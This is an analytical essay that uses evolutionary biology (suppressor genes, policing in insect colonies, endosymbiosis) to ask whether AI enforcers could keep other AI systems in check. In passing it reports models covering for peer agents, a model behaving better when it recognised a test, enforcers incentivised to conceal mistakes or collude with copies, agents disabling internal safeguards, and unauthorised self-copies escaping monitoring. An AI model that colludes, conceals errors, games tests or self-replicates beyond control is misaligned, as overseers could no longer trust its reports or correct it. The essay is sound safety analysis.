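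A host's control over its partners is the closest match to how people control AI systems today, and it doesn't require kinship or goodwill. Hendrycks gives the example of coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make by photosynthesis. A host keeps control only if it can tell good partners from bad and can do without the bad ones. Heavy dependence makes the second condition harder to meet, since a coral that lives on its algae can't easily punish them all.

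An AI enforcer would be safest in a position like a gene's. A gene that suppresses a driver cannot spread for long while the bodies that carry it fail, whereas an AI design could in principle spread while people did badly.

### Could people become members?

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises an argument by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they formed the complex cell. People would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the informational hub.

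This would take more than mutual dependence. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that partners of different kinds also need aligned reproductive interests and joint heredity, so that the pair leaves descendants as a pair. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had suggested a simple way to arrange this, which is to give each child an AI system whose algorithms come from the parents' AI systems. An AI lineage would then spread only through families that had children, and would end if those families stopped reproducing.

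The arrangement would tie AI systems to human reproduction, which is narrower than human welfare. A system could gain by encouraging its family to have more children than they wanted. The people might not be in charge, either. *Autogenic transitions* points out that the ancestor of mitochondria lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and that people could likewise end up essential but subordinate. Hochberg says that such a merger need not be threatening, because in many of life's great transitions the parts lost their autonomy and the resulting organisation was more stable. That is a fair argument about cells, but it leaves out that people care about their autonomy.

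Rainey also expects independent AI lineages to conflict with their human partners, which would call for policing, sanctions or partner choice. So a merger would still need enforcers, at least in its early stages.

### Do the police share the losses?

A suppressor gene shares the losses that a driver causes. But when an AI system defrauds or injures people, an enforcer's design loses nothing unless someone arranges for it to, so by default this condition fails for harm to people. It may hold for harm to other AI systems, such as the theft of computing power that the enforcer also uses. This suggests that enforcers left to evolve would police theft from AI systems more actively than fraud against people.

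People and AI systems both need energy, computing power and data, according to TechRadar's report on work by Müller and colleagues. Needing the same limited resources makes two parties rivals for them, but it does not mean that harm to one also harms the other.

The obvious remedy is to keep the designs under which people are harmed least and withdraw the rest. An enforcer would then share people's losses, at least those that people find out about. Suppose an enforcer overlooks an offence, and its design loses 10 units of future use if people learn of the mistake. The design loses all 10 if the enforcer reports the mistake, but an average of 3 if it stays silent and people discover three in ten such mistakes. Selection would then favour silence unless the loss was more than about 33 units for a concealed mistake that people discovered, or less than 3 for an admitted one.

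This calculation is an inference from incentives, not a test. But the models in the peer-preservation experiments covered for other agents without any reward, so an incentive to conceal would apply to systems already capable of concealment.

### Do the police profit from offences or from the places they vacate?

An AI enforcer can benefit from an offence without taking a bribe if the offender is a copy of itself. Their relatedness is then effectively 1, so an offence that spreads the offender's design also spreads the enforcer's. If an undetected fraud leads to five more installations of that design and exposure would lead to the loss of two, selection favours enforcers that don't report it.

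Clones cause much less trouble in a body or an insect colony, where high relatedness also restrains the potential offender. Copies of an AI model have a similar reason to spare each other but none to spare people. Near-identical AI systems could therefore be peaceful with each other and lenient towards each other's offences against everyone else, which is the collusion Hendrycks feared.

Using enforcers of a different design, preferably from a different developer, would remove the shared gain. In support of this, Hendrycks argues in his appendix that selfish systems with dissimilar information may do better by competing than by colluding. But a rival developer's enforcers can spread their maker's designs by removing a competitor, whether or not it did anything wrong, much as a wasp can gain by laying an egg in a cell she has emptied. Suppose regulators shut down a system with 10 per cent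 of a market, and its customers move to the remaining systems in proportion to their market share. A company that had 27 per cent of the market would then have 30 per cent.

The largest AI companies may be the most eager to provide AI enforcers. Frank suggests that strong individuals do most of the policing partly because they have more to gain from it if they control most of the group's reproduction. A dominant AI company would be in a similar position.

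A gene on another chromosome has neither of these conflicts of interest, because it is not a copy of the driver and cannot take its place. The nearest equivalent would be an enforcer whose maker sells no other AI systems and never receives the customers or computing power that a removed system leaves behind. Even that maker would need enough misconduct to stay in business, like inspectors who live on rewards for catching criminals. A fixed income would reduce this problem but would also weaken the reason to look for offences. Tests have covered only parts of this arrangement. The agents that offered more private deals when a manager's job carried a salary were competing for that job rather than for a rival's market.

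### Do the police pay for their own offences?

In the corruption game, honest policing lasts only if corrupt enforcers face a serious penalty. Whether this holds for AI depends on what counts as a penalty. Selection acts on designs, so shutting down one offending copy out of 10,000 reduces the number of copies of that design by only a ten-thousandth. The design still gains if the offence led to even two new installations before anyone noticed.

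The penalty therefore has to apply to the whole design. But withdrawing a design from enforcement removes every enforcer of that type at once. People who rely on it will hesitate to do this for the reason Hendrycks gives in his reply on artificial selection, that withdrawal may come too late once a system has become part of the infrastructure. An enforcer becomes safer from punishment as it becomes more successful, and could acquire the privileges of the corrupt police in the model without anyone intending it.

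People could preserve the threat by running several interchangeable designs. If five designs each did a fifth of the work and each could increase its workload by a quarter, the other four could cover for any one that failed. Each could also check the others' records. But separate designs may share faults. Several companies' models have been lenient towards other agents, for instance, and replacing one of these models with another would not remove the leniency.

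Punishment also requires detection, and Hendrycks doubts that selection can remove misconduct from agents that understand their situation. He writes that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, yet both persist because people restrain themselves when they might be caught and act selfishly when they can get away with it. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when it recognised a test. Breeders could not use tests to screen out enforcers that behave well only when tested.

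### Is policing cheap and hard to evade?

Of the biological conditions, the one AI enforcers come closest to meeting by default is that policing requires little sacrifice from the enforcer. A program that reads another system's records risks no injury and gives up no offspring. People can install an improved enforcer everywhere at once, while a species with a harmful driver has to wait for a suitable mutation and may never get one.

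Selecting AI agents for low costs can still make them less accurate. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* tested this with groups of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their instructions. New agents, given rewritten versions of the most profitable agents' instructions, replaced those that ran out of money. In one market, wrong answers were expensive, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In another, agents paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, and mistakes cost nothing. The average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent.

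The agents could not have planned this. Accuracy fell in the second market because answers that use fewer tokens also tend to be worse, and it did not fall in groups that lost agents at random.

An AI enforcer kept because it was cheap to run might lose its vigilance in the same way, although the experiment tested arithmetic, not policing. Boudry and Friederich could reply that no sensible owner would keep a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten, but an owner can check arithmetic more easily than policing. If a monitor reports no offences, it may be careless or there may be none to report. The owner could find out by planting offences among its cases, as long as the monitor could not tell them from the other cases.

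Evasion is a more serious problem. Boudry and Friederich note that developers borrow ideas from each other, so innovations pass between AI lineages that do not descend from one another. They take this as a sign that AI evolution is not typically Darwinian. A method of avoiding detection by an enforcer could therefore spread to systems that did not evolve it themselves, though defences could spread just as fast.

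Hendrycks also suggests controls inside the agent, including an "artificial conscience", a separate module that assesses each planned action and blocks the immoral ones. The agent could disable this module, as a cell can disable its machinery for suicide, and Hendrycks accepts that the module must be robust enough to prevent this. Other neural networks could avoid that weakness by inspecting the agent from outside. Inspecting for dishonesty would still miss an agent that believed its dangerous plan was safe, and Hendrycks expects selection to favour such self-deception.

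### Can people close off competition at the source?

An AI system that cannot influence how many copies of it exist has nothing to gain by competing to be copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want this lack of influence to be the main safeguard. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the reproduction of AI systems must remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". In the domesticated conditions that Boudry and Friederich describe, people already have much of this control, but it is split among many companies.

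Even if people control which AI systems are copied, the systems can still compete for the approval of whoever does the copying. Fair meiosis suggests that people could choose at random which enforcers in a fleet to copy, and let the size of the whole fleet depend on how well the people it protects are doing. No enforcer could then gain at another's expense, and each design would spread only if the fleet did its job. But random copying would also stop people from favouring the best enforcers in the fleet, so improvement would have to come from comparing fleets or from deliberate redesign.

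Controls on copying can fail even when only a few copies escape. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes a coding agent that is allowed to copy itself to divide up large tasks. A few copies begin to multiply outside the authorised system, and monitoring removes them fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Every unauthorised lineage dies out, but the total number of unauthorised copies can still grow because the authorised population keeps starting new lineages.

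Suppose every hundred authorised copies produce one escaped copy per generation, and each escaped copy is replaced by half a successor on average. With a steady 1,000 authorised copies, the number of escaped copies settles at 20. If the authorised population instead doubles every generation, there are about 6,800 escaped copies after ten generations, even though monitoring has not worsened.

Cadotte also shows that a population can exceed a limit even when every test suggested it would stay below it. If 95 per cent of agents make unauthorised copies 1 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent do so 10 per cent of the time, the average is 1.45 per cent, well below a limit of 3 per cent. But if the riskier agents leave one and a half times as many successors as the others, the average passes the limit in the fifth generation, even though no agent has changed its behaviour. Changes of policy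 can have similar effects. In another of Cadotte's examples, either of two sets of rules would drive a population to extinction on its own, but alternating between them doubles the population every generation. That could happen if one set let only agents on network A copy themselves, each placing two copies on network B, and the other set did the reverse.

These results are mathematical, so confirming them doesn't require running an AI system. Whether they apply to a real population depends on how its agents multiply. Imperfect control could also select for agents that resist it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to spread.

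Complete control would require every developer and government to cooperate, including those that expect to gain by letting their systems multiply. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would also have to know when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls, and they propose a risk assessment to determine this. Cadotte notes that even if controls kept unauthorised copying low, people could become worse off, because systems that reproduce only with permission can still do harm.

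### Does competition between groups reward people's welfare?

In Frank's models, policing can spread because better-policed groups produce more offspring. The comparable groups in AI might be the fleets that different companies or countries operate. A fleet grows when customers pay for it or a government funds it, so competition favors fleets that improve people's welfare only as far as that welfare affects what customers and governments spend.

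Competition and regulation can sometimes make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, settlements over the airline's poor security contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power doesn't depend on customers' choices in this way, but it has also become safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate, because engineers understand how a reactor fails much better than how an AI system fails.

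Unlike passengers, many of the people an AI enforcer should protect would not be customers of the company that runs it. Suppose one company spends 5 per cent of its income on enforcers that prevent harm to customers and outsiders alike, while a rival spends 2 per cent on enforcers that protect only customers. Customers see no difference, and the rival has more to spend on growth. Liability law could reverse the advantage if the rival had to pay more than 3 per cent of its income for the harm it allowed to outsiders, but only where courts can trace the harm and someone is left who can sue.

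Competition between groups could become stronger and still reward growth rather than the welfare of their members. *Autogenic transitions* observes that businesses compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If AI systems came to hold a company's routines and knowledge, copying those systems into new settings could produce descendant companies. The market would then favour the companies that spread most reliably, and they would tend to keep the employees who complied with the AI system's decisions. Enforcers in such a company would help it grow, and they would police its staff as well as others.

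Selection between groups also requires that some groups survive when others fail. Airlines became safer over many accidents, each of which the industry survived. If the first serious failure of AI enforcement were a catastrophe for everyone, no better-policed group would remain to replace the one that failed.
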